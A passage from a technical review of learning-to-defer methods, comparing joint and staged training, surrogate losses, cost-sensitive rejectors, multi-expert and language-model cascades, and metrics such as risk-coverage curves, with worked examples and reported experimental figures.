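The fall in the classifier's accuracy also makes deferral look more beneficial than it is. The jointly trained system is 30 points more accurate than its own classifier, but 4 of those points arise only because joint training made the classifier less accurate on inputs it no longer had to answer. The fair comparison is with a classifier trained to work alone, and the system is 26 points more accurate than that.

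Mozannar and Sontag tested the idea in 200 trials on artificial data with ten features. Each trial drew new group sizes and bell-shaped clusters for each class in each group, with 1,000 inputs for training and 1,000 for testing. The expert used the best rule for one of the groups, and all the trained models were linear. With α = 0, joint training beat the confidence baseline by an average of 6.39 points of system accuracy, with a 95% interval of 3.71 to 9.06. It differed by 0.22 points from a system that had the group labels, with an interval that included zero.

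With α at 0.5 or 1, joint training only matched the confidence baseline. The gain appeared only when the classifier could ignore the inputs that the expert got right, so the extra class and the joint loss were not enough alone. Mozannar and Sontag reported only system accuracy for this experiment, so the fall in A0 follows from the design of the example and was not measured.

### When joint training is worth it

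A classifier that can fit both groups has less to gain from ignoring one of them. In *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) bound the advantage, on two-class problems, of joint training over staged training, which fits the classifier first and the rejector afterwards. They assume that both reach their best possible result. They measure a model family's flexibility by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can split into two classes in every possible way.

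For any family of classifiers with VC dimension d, there is some combination of data and expert on which joint training raises S by at least 1/(d + 1) over staged training. Classifiers with straight boundaries in ten dimensions have a VC dimension of 11, so their worst-case gap is at least 8.3 points. For well-chosen families, the gap is at most the rejector's VC dimension divided by the classifier's. If these are 10 and 1,000, staged training loses at most 1 point.

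Staged training can outperform joint training when expert answers are scarce. Basic joint training needs the expert's answer on every example, whereas staged training can fit the classifier on a large dataset without expert answers and then fit only the rejector on a small dataset that has them. Charusaie and colleagues show that staged training can give a better guarantee if the classifier's family includes the best possible classifier.

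If the expert has answered every training example, Mozannar and Sontag's method may instead have the advantage. They argue that it needs less data than the confidence baseline, because it trains one network and the baseline trains two.

### Invalid estimates of the expert's accuracy

Joint training can make good decisions and still give a poor estimate of q, the expert's chance of being right. At the minimum of Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate, the output for "defer" is q/(1 + q), so dividing that output by one minus itself should give q. For an expert who is right 95% of the time, the output should be 0.487. If it is slightly too high, at 0.55, the estimate of q becomes 1.22, which is impossible for a probability.

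In a test with a simulated expert on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Verma and Nalisnick found that the estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped the estimates at 1, the average gap between the estimated and actual accuracy was 7.58 percentage points.

Their repair is a one-vs-all loss, which replaces the competition between outputs with separate yes-or-no questions. Each class has an output that estimates whether it is the right answer, and one more output estimates whether the expert is right. This last estimate always lies between 0 and 1, and its average gap was 3.01 points. The decision rule is unchanged, the loss is also consistent, and the system's accuracy was comparable or better across their tests. The repair therefore mainly benefits people who use the estimate itself, for example to decide whether a reading is worth paying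 for. The main drawback is that the classifier's outputs no longer sum to 1, so only the probability of its top answer is usable. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all training may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are very rare.

### Underfitting when deferral has a cost

Deferring can cost money, as when a hospital pays for a reading or a cascade calls a larger model. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that adding a fixed cost k for each deferral to the system loss can badly damage the classifier. In the form of the surrogate they studied, the cost adds a term that treats every wrong answer as partly right.

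Suppose the right answer for an input is certain, and the expert is certain to get it wrong. With L classes, the best output is (1 + k)/(1 + Lk) for the right answer and k/(1 + Lk) for each wrong answer. For k = 0.1, these are 0.92 and 0.08 with two classes, and 0.10 and 0.009 with 100 classes. The right answer still has the highest output, but the gap is so small with 100 classes that a network trained on limited data can easily put another answer first. Mozannar and Sontag's original version has this problem only on inputs that the expert gets wrong. The one-vs-all loss also has it once it includes a cost.

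Narasimhan and colleagues propose two fixes. Both train the classifier as if there were no penalty for deferring. The simpler one then corrects the threshold. It estimates how likely the classifier and the expert are each to be wrong, and defers when the classifier's probability of error is at least the expert's plus k. The same trained model therefore works for every value of k.

The other repair freezes the classifier and trains a new rejector on the classifier's mistakes. Each example pushes the rejector towards deferring if the classifier was wrong, and towards keeping in proportion to the expert's error plus k. Suppose that on one kind of film the classifier is wrong 15% of the time and the radiologist 3%, and that a reading costs 5% as much as an error, so k is 0.05. The average push is 0.15 towards deferring and 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08 towards keeping, so the rejector learns to defer these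 films.

On image datasets where the experts specialized in some classes, both repairs gave higher system accuracy than the joint losses at most deferral rates. The gains were largest when the penalty for deferring was high and the systems deferred little. In that range, the jointly trained systems did much worse than the small classifier alone. Correcting the threshold worked slightly better on the images, while training a new rejector worked better with linear models, whose probability estimates are poor. Both repairs depend on a good first-stage classifier, and its errors carry over into the final system.

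### Missing a perfect solution

Consistency guarantees the best rule only if the network can represent any function. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied cases in which a straight boundary for the classifier and another for the rejector would together make no errors. They report that earlier training methods fail to find such a pair.

The problem is hard for any method. Suppose the expert always answers "no". The final answer is then "yes" only if the rejector keeps the input and the classifier outputs "yes", so the "yes" inputs are those on the correct side of both boundaries. Computer scientists already knew that finding two such boundaries from examples is intractable in the worst case, so no efficient algorithm can always find a pair that does even slightly better than guessing unless NP = RP, which most of them believe is false.

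For small problems, Mozannar and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimization problem that commercial software can solve exactly. It minimizes the system's errors on the training data and can include a cap on deferrals, but it needs two yes-or-no variables for every training example and becomes slow on large datasets. For larger problems, they propose a new surrogate:

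loss = −2 log (P(y) + 1[expert right] × P(defer))

When the expert is right, the network can lower this loss by answering correctly or by deferring. Suppose it gives 0.98 to "defer" and 0.01 to the right answer. The new loss is 0.02, while Mozannar and Sontag's is 4.63 because it also penalizes the low probability of the right answer, even though the system defers and won't use the network's answer. Their loss is lowest on such an input when "defer" and the right answer each get 0.5. The new loss therefore has the effect of α without needing a separate weight. However, it has more than one local minimum, so training can stop at a poor one, and Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether it is consistent in the usual sense.

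On artificial data for which a perfect classifier-rejector pair exists, the new surrogate reached a system accuracy of 97.9%, compared with 89.1% for Mozannar and Sontag's loss and 91.8% for one-vs-all. The same table lists 99.2% for the older loss of Madras and colleagues, which contradicts the claim that all earlier methods fail. But when Mozannar and Sontag used that older loss with a large image network, the network fit its training data so well that deferring never lowered the loss, and the system learned never to defer.

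When even the best possible pair had an error of 7.5%, the exact program had an error of 11.2%, the new surrogate 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%. On real data, the new surrogate did only about as well as the best existing methods. Mozannar and colleagues recommend first comparing two confidence estimates, because this is simple and often works well.

They also acknowledge that a classifier trained with their loss can make many errors on the deferred inputs. To limit this, they mix in some ordinary cross-entropy on all inputs, which should protect A0 but loses the guarantee of finding a perfect pair of classifier and rejector.

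### Density-ratio losses

Retraining a large model is expensive, so some recent work goes back to fixed classifiers. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) trains only the rejector, to estimate whether an input is more typical of the classifier's successes or of the expert's. The method makes two copies of each training example. It labels one copy "classifier" and gives it a weight of exp(−loss/γ), where the loss is the classifier's and γ sets how sharply the weight falls as the loss grows. It labels the other copy "expert" and gives it a weight based on the expert's loss. A model learns to predict the label from the input, and the system defers inputs that the model scores as typical of the expert.

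With a loss of 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and γ = 0.5, a right answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one a weight of 0.135. If the classifier is right on 85% of films of some kind and the radiologist on 97%, their average weights are 0.870 and 0.974. The ratio of the classifier's average to the radiologist's is 0.89, so a system that defers when the ratio is below 1 defers these films. When the same γ is used for both, the ratio is below 1 exactly when the radiologist's accuracy q exceeds the classifier's accuracy p, so a cut-off of 1 maximizes S.

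Other cut-offs may not give the best rule. On another film, the classifier is right 50% of the time and the radiologist 60%. The ratio for this film is 0.87, so a system that can defer only one of the two films would defer this one, even though doing so adds 10 points to the chance of a right answer and deferring the other would add 12. The paper proves that, for a deferral cost above zero, using different values of γ for the classifier and the expert can restore the best rule. Its main experiments use equal values and try a range of cut-offs.

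Those experiments used everyday photographs and medical images, with larger or more specialized networks as the experts. On clean data, all the methods performed similarly. When the researchers added wrong labels, made some classes rare or gave the expert a speciality, some version of the new loss was usually the best or second best. The simple target of 1, 0 or −1 did better in two of these settings, including one with images of skin lesions, but did very badly in another with images of tissue samples. A plain confidence threshold also did very badly on the skin images with a specialist expert.

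## What have experiments found when the accuracies are reported together?

Studies of deferral usually report system accuracy, S, and often coverage, c. Fewer report accepted accuracy, A, or the expert's accuracy on the deferred inputs, E. When a study reports three of these four figures, readers can usually calculate the fourth from S = cA + (1 − c)E. Mozannar and Sontag report all four for some of their image experiments, which makes those systems the easiest to analyze.

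### Photographs and a simulated expert

Mozannar and Sontag began with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Their expert is a simulation that is always right on the first k classes and guesses at random on the rest. With k = 5, it is right on 55% of all images. The classifier alone is right on 90.47%. It would have done better, but they deliberately limited it by using a small network and no altered copies of the training images.

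The table gives system accuracy, in percent, for joint training with two values of the weight α, for the baseline that compares two confidence estimates, and for a rejector that learns only to recognize the expert's classes.

| Classes the expert knows (k) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, α = 1 | 90.41 | 91.47 | 93.40 | 96.49 | 97.70 |
| Joint training, α = 0.5 | 90.92 | 91.94 | 93.66 | 97.11 | 99.00 |
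| Two confidence estimates | 90.47 | 90.71 | 92.52 | 95.50 | 98.05 |
| Recognizing the expert's classes | 89.54 | 89.48 | 90.64 | 95.28 | 98.16 |

The rejector in the last row is not ideal only because it sometimes mistakes one class for another. Each image it wrongly defers goes to an expert who has a 10% chance of being right, so the system was less accurate than the classifier alone when k was small.

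For k = 5, the paper also gives coverage and A. Joint training with α = 1 kept 71.35% of the images and the confidence baseline kept 72.12%, so the two can be compared almost directly. The classifier was right on 95.42% of the images it kept with joint training and 92.45% with the baseline. The expert was right on 88.81% of the images it received with joint training and 92.8% with the baseline. The classifier answers about two and a half times as many images as the expert, so its 3-point gain raises system accuracy more than the expert's 4-point loss lowers it.

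The baseline also shows how far error-detection accuracy, Q, can diverge from S. If its classifier is the network that scores 90.47% alone, it would have been right on about 85% of the deferred images. Deferring raised S by 2 points because the expert did better on those images, but it lowered Q from 90.5% to about 71% because the classifier would have got most of them right.

### Less training data

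With only 2,000 training images and k = 5, joint training reached a system accuracy of 70.12%, compared with 62.33% for the baseline. Joint training did better by keeping fewer images and classifying them more accurately. It kept 35.87% of the images and was right on 71.51% of them, while the baseline kept 72.93% and was right on 59%.

Solving for E gives about 69% with joint training and 71% with the baseline, so the expert was no more accurate on the images that joint training deferred, though it received far more of them. Since this expert is perfect on half of the classes and right 10% of the time on the others, E also indicates which classes the deferred images came from. Joint training sent the expert about 85% of the images from the classes it knows, and the baseline sent about 37%. Joint training also sent 44% of the images from the unfamiliar classes, which is a poor use of an expert,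 but its classifier was weak enough that deferring so many images still improved the system's overall accuracy.

As the training set grew from 1,000 to 50,000 images, coverage under joint training rose from 25.7% to 71.35%. The baseline's coverage stayed between 66% and 75%, although with 1,000 training images its classifier was right on barely half of the images it kept.

### Human labels

In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) object that the skill of simulated experts of this kind depends on a single feature of the input or on none, whereas people are more likely to err on difficult cases. A rejector may learn that an expert is good at the first five classes much more easily than it learns a real person's weaknesses.

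Mozannar and Sontag simulated a more realistic expert using CIFAR-10H, which adds fifty crowdworkers' labels to each CIFAR-10 test image. This expert gives each image one label, drawn at random in proportion to the crowdworkers' answers. It is right on 95.22% of images, and does worse on cats than on horses.

Only the 10,000 test images have human labels. Mozannar and Sontag used half of them for training and half for testing, and repeated this with ten random splits. In the method they call "impute", a model is trained on the first half to predict when the expert errs. It is then applied to the 50,000 training images without human labels, and joint training uses its predictions. A two-step version trains on those 50,000 images and then fine-tunes on the half with human labels used for training.

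| | S | c | A | E, from the formula | Expert on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training, imputed labels | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Joint training, two steps | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| Two confidence estimates | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

The paper's own figure for the baseline's E is 90.94%. The small difference arises because the formula uses averages over the ten splits.

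The last column is the accuracy the expert would have had on the images the classifier kept. Call it K. It follows from the expert's overall accuracy, E0, because E0 = cK + (1 − c)E. Subtracting this from the formula for S gives the gain over using the expert alone:

S − E0 = c(A − K)

With imputed labels, the classifier is about 2 points more accurate than the expert on the half of the images it keeps, so the system beats the expert by about 1 point. The baseline's classifier is right on 96.09% of the images it keeps, nearly a point above the expert's overall accuracy of 95.22%. That comparison is misleading because the kept images are easier than average for the expert too, and the expert would have been right on slightly more of them. The baseline system's accuracy of 95.09% is therefore no better than the expert's.

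The baseline saves the expert's time. It defers 205 images in 1,000, while joint training with imputed labels defers 483 and gets 12 more final answers right. The expert therefore reads about 23 more images for each additional right answer.

### A rejector that finds more errors and costs more

A rejector can also improve on A and S and still be a bad choice, as in the study of warm-water days on the Columbia River. Yu and colleagues trained their classifier on days before 2011 and tested it on 1,208 days from 2015 onwards, all between August and November, and it was right on 92.7% of the test days. They then tried different rejectors on this fixed classifier, with a perfect simulated reviewer and the same penalties as described earlier, which were 100 for missing a warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for a review.

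The learned error predictor combines six groups of signals, including the classifier's confidence, disagreement between models and the distance from the training data. When given a wrong prediction and a right one, it assigned the higher risk to the wrong prediction 88.9% of the time, compared with 86.9% for confidence alone. Yet its cost was higher, at 0.567 per day compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule, which uses only the classifier's confidence. The learned predictor sent 44.0% of days to review, and Chow's rule sent 31.0%.

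Yu and colleagues point to the 1% cut-off for reviewing a prediction of "cool". The predictor had to estimate such small risks from 1,195 examples, about 8% of which were errors. A predictor can rank errors well over the whole range and still give inaccurate estimates near 1%.

One of the authors' earlier hand-made rules caught 93.2% of the classifier's errors, more than any other policy, by sending 74.8% of days to review. It cost 1.244 per day. The published costs, review rates and accuracies are enough to work out which errors each policy left.

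| | Never defer | Learned error predictor | Hand-made rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days reviewed | 0% | 44.0% | 74.8% |
| Warm days missed | 30 | 0 | 6 |
| False alarms | 58 | 51 | 0 |
| A | 92.7% | 92.5% | 98.0% |
| S | 92.7% | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| Q | 92.7% | 54.8% | 31.5% |
| Cost per day | 2.63 | 0.567 | 1.244 |

The hand-made rule removed every false alarm and left six missed warm days. The learned predictor left 51 false alarms, which together cost less than two missed warm days. A and S are both highest for the hand-made rule because they count every error equally, and Q is highest for never deferring, so none of the three accuracies is highest for the policy with the lowest cost.

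Yu and colleagues also tried a simpler method without a reviewer, in which the classifier predicts "warm" at a much lower probability. The cost fell to 0.596 per day, only slightly above the learned predictor's.

They also replaced the perfect reviewer with simulated ones who made random errors. A reviewer with 90% accuracy lowered S from 92.7% to 91.3%, and one with 95% accuracy raised it to 93.6%, which is consistent with the break-even accuracy of 93.05%. Since the simulated errors don't depend on the day, this agreement follows almost entirely from the algebra. It is weak evidence about real reviewers, who may find the deferred days harder than average.

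When the reviewer was 70% accurate, a rule that accounted for the reviewer's accuracy reduced reviews from 44.0% to 36.8% of days and cost from 1.994 to 1.563. S was still 84.2%, far below the accuracy of the classifier alone.

The ranking of the two rejectors depends on the classifier. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with twelve other classifiers, and the learned predictor had a lower cost than Chow's rule on six of them. Confidence recalibrated separately for "warm" and "cool" predictions also beat Chow's rule on six. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from correcting the probabilities, and little from the additional signals. The task is also easy, since a model that used only the month was right on 94.1% of days.

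At ten other river stations, the classifier was wrong on between 33.6% and 82.8% of days, depending on the station. A check for unfamiliar inputs sent every day at every station to review. This left the classifier no days to answer, so A was undefined and S equaled the reviewer's accuracy. Chow's rule still let the classifier answer on at least 64% of days at each station.

### Measured cases of S rising as A falls

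In most of these comparisons, S and A rise together. Mozannar and Sontag's experiment on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, used a simulated expert that was right 94% of the time on the first k classes and guessed on the others. As k rose from 10 to 100 in steps of ten, coverage under joint training fell from 89% to 49%, and S and A rose at every step. The classifier kept fewer and easier images, while the expert became competent on more of the rest.

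There are exceptions, though few are clean. The table lists four from Mozannar and Sontag's results and one from Yu and colleagues'.

| Experiment | Change | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, confidence baseline | Expert knows 50 classes, not 40 | 80.75% → 81.92% | 84.75% → 84.62% |
| CIFAR-10, older joint loss | Expert knows 8 classes, not 7 | 90.40% → 94.48% | about 90.4% → 89.38% |
| CIFAR-10, joint training, k = 5 | α is 0.5, not 1 | 93.40% → 93.66% | 95.42% → about 93.6% |
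| Hate speech, moderator weaker on one group | Rejector has the moderator's true accuracy for each group | 90.60% → 91.09% | 93.68% → 92.57% |
| Columbia River, 95% accurate reviewer | Learned predictor defers 44% of days | 92.7% → 93.6% | 92.7% → 92.5% |

In the CIFAR-100 case, coverage stayed at about 87% and E rose from 54.8% to 64.4%. The expert's improvement accounts for the whole rise in S. The fall in A amounts to about 11 of some 8,670 images and could easily be due to chance.

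In this experiment, a system trained with the older loss, which Madras and colleagues introduced, eventually stops deferring altogether. With k = 8, the best system appeared about halfway through training, before the rejector had stopped deferring. It kept 46.27% of images, and the expert was right on 98.81% of the others. But its half-trained classifier would have been right on only about 86% of all images. A fell because the classifier was worse, even though the rejector gave it slightly easier images than average.

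Lowering α changes both the classifier and the rejector. E rose from 88.81% to 93.71%. The paper gives no exact value of A for α = 0.5, but S and E are almost equal, so A must be close to both. S rose by only 26 images in 10,000, although α = 0.5 had the higher S for every k from 1 to 9.

The hate-speech comparison is the cleanest because both systems use a classifier trained alone, so the main difference is the rejector. The simulated moderator was right on about 90% of tweets in African-American English and 75% of the others. When the rejector was given those two accuracies instead of having to estimate them, the whole system's accuracy was 0.5 points higher, and the classifier's accuracy on the tweets it kept was 1.1 points lower. Both differences are larger than the reported variation between five splits of the data. As with policy Y, the better rejector probably had the classifier handle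 difficult tweets that the other rejector deferred, on which the moderator was even less accurate than the classifier. The paper doesn't give the coverages that would confirm this.

On the Columbia River, the learned predictor defers many "cool" predictions that are almost certainly right, because a miss is penalized so heavily. The deferred days were therefore slightly easier for the classifier than the days it kept. A fell by a fraction of a point, as one would expect from the penalties, but the drop was too small to distinguish from chance.

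### Language models that pass on their doubtful answers

With language models, the expert is often another model. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) tested this kind of deferral on the video game Doom. A fast model chooses a command, such as attacking an enemy or opening a door, and can pass the decision to a slower model that reasons in writing before it answers. The test had 600 decisions from 42 games, and hand-written rules supplied the right answers.

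The slower model, Qwen3.6, was right on 69% of the decisions. The table shows the results when different fast models deferred the 30% of decisions on which they were least confident. The figures for random deferral are calculated from the accuracies of the two models, and the last column is the gain in S divided by 0.3.

| Fast model | Alone | 30% deferred at random | 30% deferred by confidence | E − D |
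|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 60% | 75% | +63 points |
| Laya-v3, trained on the game | 59% | 62% | 72% | +43 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 63% | 62% | +7 points |
| doomGemma, trained on the game | 86% | 81% | 84% | −7 points |

The base version of Laya gained 19 points and also ended up more accurate than the slower model. Its accuracy on the deferred decisions, D, would have been at least 63 points below the slower model's, and so at most 37%. A, which Bailo doesn't report, would then be between 64% and 80%. A rejector that deferred only Laya's mistakes would have reached 76%, so a better rejector could have added almost nothing at that rate.

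Kev 9B was more accurate than Laya but gained almost nothing from deferral, because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Across nine fast models, each tested with two orderings of the options, the gain over random deferral was strongly correlated with how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (rank correlation 0.87). A team that picked the most accurate classifier first and added a rejector afterwards would have chosen the wrong model here.

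Laya's confidence was useful because it differed between kinds of decision. It was high on decisions to fight, 98% of which the model got right, and low on decisions to leave through the exit, all of which it got wrong. Within any one kind of decision, its confidence was no better than chance at picking out the mistakes. A rejector given only the kind of situation might therefore do about as well, much as Sun and colleagues' best X-ray rejector needed only the name of the finding.

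Deferring some of doomGemma's decisions to Qwen3.6 never gave higher accuracy than keeping them all. doomGemma's confidence was informative, and deferring by confidence was 3 points more accurate than deferring at random. But even on the decisions it was least sure of, doomGemma was about 7 points more accurate than the slower Qwen3.6. Deferring lowered the whole system's accuracy (S) from 86% to 84%, while accuracy on the kept decisions (A) almost certainly rose. A test without the expert would miss this failure.

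Deferring can raise accuracy even when the expert is the less accurate model overall. Laya alone was right on 56% of the decisions. Gemma 4, another slow model, was right on 50%, partly because it often ran out of space before answering. Deferring 30% of Laya's decisions to Gemma 4 raised accuracy to 67%.

These results are weakest on the claim that the combination beats both of its members. Laya's lead over Qwen3.6 was 6 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 11, and Bailo had picked both the fast model and the deferral rate on the same questions used to measure it. When he chose them on half of the games and tested them on the other half, the gain over random deferral was still 13 points, but the interval for the lead over the better member ran from −12 to 11. With Laya's options in random order, the gain over random deferral fell to 7 points. The results still suggest that the combination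 roughly matches the slower model's accuracy with under a third of its calls.

Bailo's test also gave the slower model all the time it needed, but the game requires a decision every half second. The slower model writes about 1,300 tokens per decision, so deferring 30% of decisions to it is impossible in the game. Bailo therefore let it set plans that lasted for many decisions. The system did not reach the exit in any of the 33 games, and it covered as much of the map with a fixed instruction to explore as with the slower model's plans.

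### Cascades of several models

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested whether adding more models to a cascade keeps raising S. Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight language models and tested them on five benchmarks, with nine ways of scoring confidence. Cascades of two models were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate on average than choosing a single model. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and raised accuracy by at most 0.43 points in the rest.

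The quality of the confidence scores seems to be the main limit. When Bouchard simulated scores that reliably indicated only whether the current model was right, longer cascades did help on four of the five benchmarks. He also shows that the gain over random deferral splits into two terms, as the earlier formula for S − S(random) does, and that both terms depend on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

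Deferral can help even when the more accurate model answers first. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) chains three models that check text for false statements, starting with the strongest. Each model passes its lowest-confidence items to the next. For three types of error, balanced accuracy, which weights each class equally, peaked when the strongest model passed on 20% to 30% of items and eventually fell at higher rates. For another type, every deferral rate above zero made the results worse. No single deferral rate would therefore have been best for every type.

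*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) finds a similar peak with several experts and no trained rejector. Its classifier returns a set of plausible answers, and a setting controls how often the set may leave out the right answer. A stricter setting makes the sets larger and sends more inputs to the experts. S approaches the best expert's accuracy at one extreme of the setting and the classifier's accuracy at the other. For a range of settings in between, S is higher than both.

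None of these peaks shows how A changed. Studies that separate the kept inputs from the deferred ones often leave out the expert, as Ali and colleagues did with their orthopaedic notes. Their rules reduced the classifier's unreviewed errors from about 1,425 to 564 in 5,000 notes, but the effect on S is unknown.

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (2026) uses a human-readable decision tree that can defer to a more complex model. On the Bike dataset, the tree's error was 1.57% on the inputs it kept and 14.88% on those it deferred. Errors were more than nine times as common among the deferred inputs, so the rejector did find the difficult ones. But the tree would still have been right on 85% of them, so deferring improves S only if the complex model is more accurate than that on the same inputs.

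### When additional experts make the system worse

Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that giving a rejector more experts to choose from can lower the S that training reaches. In principle, the best achievable S can't fall, because the rejector can ignore the extra experts. The researchers trained a small network on ImageNet and added simulated specialists one at a time. Each specialist was right on 85% of images of its own five dog breeds and 75% of images of other dogs, and guessed on everything else. As the number of specialists grew, the classifier's accuracy over all images fell, and so did S.

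The joint loss causes this because it makes the classes and the experts share one set of probabilities. It divides each class's true probability by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. In the earlier example, with a single radiologist who was right 90% of the time, the outputs for the two diagnoses were 0.42 and 0.11. With eight such experts, they would be 0.10 and 0.02, and a network trained on limited data can more easily confuse them. Liu and colleagues reduce the problem by rewarding, on each training example, only the correct expert that the network currently scores highest.

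*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* argues that this repair teaches the network to avoid the other experts who were also right, so a specialist in a rare class may never be chosen. Its proposed method instead gives each expert a separate output. In the paper's comparison, this was the only method that stayed stable as experts were added and that, on all three real datasets, beat a classifier trained alone.

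## How can rejectors that accept different shares of inputs be compared?

When two rejectors accept the same share of a classifier's answers, the one with the higher accepted accuracy, A, has kept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When the shares differ, a higher A may only mean that the rejector accepts fewer answers. Suppose no expert is available, so rejected inputs get no answer. Of the 1,000 inputs in the three-group example, policy X answers 600 and gets 30 wrong, for an A of 95%. Policy Y answers 800 and gets 90 wrong, for an A of 88.75%. Y gives 140 more right answers and 60 more wrong ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which A and coverage don't measure.

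X and Y rank the inputs in the same order. Both accept the group on which the classifier is most accurate, and Y also accepts the next group. Choosing between them only means choosing a cut-off, whereas choosing between two rejectors usually also means deciding which one ranks inputs better.

### Fixing the coverage or the accuracy

The simplest way to compare two rejectors is to adjust both cut-offs until the coverages match, then compare A. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on abstention in scientific reasoning, reports error rates at 80% and 90% coverage for this purpose. If policy Y's cut-off moves to 60% coverage, Y becomes identical to X and the difference in A disappears.

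Rejectors can also be compared by their coverage at a set minimum A. With a minimum of 90%, the ranking that X and Y are based on can accept 75% of inputs. A rejector that could accept only 70% of the same classifier's answers at that minimum would be worse.

This comparison is fair only if both rejectors' true error rates meet the target, and a small test set can make a rejector look better than it is. A rejector with a true error rate of 5% will show 4% or less on 500 accepted inputs about 18% of the time. In *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues address this problem for software that identifies molecules from mass spectra. They use half of their test spectra to choose the cut-off. For each candidate, they calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, set so that the chosen cut-off has at most a 0.1% chance of missing the target. Among the cut-offs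 whose bound meets the target, they take the one with the largest coverage, and they report its coverage and error rate on the other half. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) measures how far rejectors land from the target, as the average distance between the target error rate and the one on test data over a range of targets.

Both remedies need an adjustable cut-off, which not every rejector has. Condessa and colleagues tested a rejector for aerial images that treats "reject" as an extra class and takes neighbouring pixels into account. They could not set the fraction it rejected in advance, and had to rerun the whole procedure each time they changed it. A team with such a rejector may have only a few points to compare, all at different coverages.

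### Putting a cost on rejection

A cost for rejection makes any two points comparable. With the penalties of Chow's rule, 1 for an error and k (between 0 and 1) for a rejection, the average cost per input is:

cost = c(1 − A) + k(1 − c)

Condessa and colleagues restate this in terms of error-detection accuracy, Q, for two rejectors that share a classifier. If one rejects a fraction r₁ and the other a smaller fraction r₀, the first has the lower cost when:

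Q₁ > Q₀ + (2k − 1)(r₁ − r₀)

When k is one half, the last term is zero and the rejector with the higher Q is better. Ranking rejectors by Q therefore amounts to assuming that a rejection is half as bad as an error. If a rejection is less than half as bad as an error, the rejector that rejects more inputs can be better even with a lower Q.

Policy X has a Q of 72% and rejects 40% of inputs, and policy Y has a Q of 80% and rejects 20%. X is better if 0.72 > 0.80 + 0.2(2k − 1), which means that k must be below 0.3. The same answer follows from the counts, since X avoids 60 errors by rejecting 200 more inputs, and 60/200 is 0.3. It is also the classifier's error rate on group 2, the only group that the two policies treat differently. Repeating the comparison with the two trivial policies gives the best choice for every k:

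| Cost of a rejection, k | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Reject everything |
| 0.05 to 0.30 | X |
| 0.30 to 0.45 | Y |
| Above 0.45 | Accept everything |

A designer who can't put an exact value on k may still know that it lies in one of these ranges.

The first formula also shows that the A needed to offset lower coverage depends on k. To match policy Y's cost, a system with 60% coverage needs an A of 88.3% if k is 0.1 and 95% if k is 0.3. If k is 0.5, it would need an A of more than 100%, so no system with that coverage could match Y. The formula also works for systems with different classifiers, whereas the condition on Q requires a shared classifier.

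For rejectors that share a classifier, Condessa and colleagues name three cases in which one wins whatever the cost:

- Both reject the same number of inputs, and one keeps more right answers.
- Both keep the same number of right answers, and one rejects more. Its extra rejections are all errors.
- Both keep the same number of wrong answers, and one rejects less. Its extra accepted answers are all right.

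In each case, the better rejector keeps at least as many right answers as the other and no more wrong ones. X and Y fit none of these cases, because Y keeps more right answers and more wrong ones than X.

### Risk–coverage curves

Researchers who develop rejectors often don't know what coverage or cost a future user will have, so they vary the cut-off across its full range and plot the error rate among accepted inputs, 1 − A, against coverage. This error rate is called the selective risk, and the plot is called the risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve, AURC, is the average error rate over all coverages, so lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates AURC as the plain average of the error rates on the input with the highest confidence, the two with the highest confidence, and so on up to the full test set.

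Suppose a classifier gets three of five inputs right, and two rejectors, F and G, rank its five answers from most to least confident. F ranks the two wrong answers first and last, while G ranks them second and fourth.

| Inputs accepted | Next input, F | Error rate, F | Next input, G | Error rate, G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | 100% | Right | 0% |
| 2 | Right | 50% | Wrong | 50% |
| 3 | Right | 33.3% | Right | 33.3% |
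| 4 | Right | 25% | Wrong | 50% |
| 5 | Wrong | 40% | Right | 40% |

The AURC is 0.497 for F and 0.347 for G. A random ranking would average 0.40, and a perfect one, which puts both wrong answers last, would score 0.13.

G has a clearly better AURC than F. But a team that plans to accept 80% of inputs should choose F, because its error rate at that coverage is half of G's. When two curves cross, the rejector with the better average over all coverages can be the wrong choice for a particular use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a case where a policy that did better at coverages of 50% to 70% had a good area under its curve but was the worse choice at 80%.

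Two published AURCs may also differ because people calculated them differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling the predictions of five separately trained models can give quite a different area from averaging the five models' areas, because their confidence scores are on different scales. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) proves that estimates from a finite sample are generally biased, though the bias disappears as the sample grows.

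### Objections to AURC and a replacement

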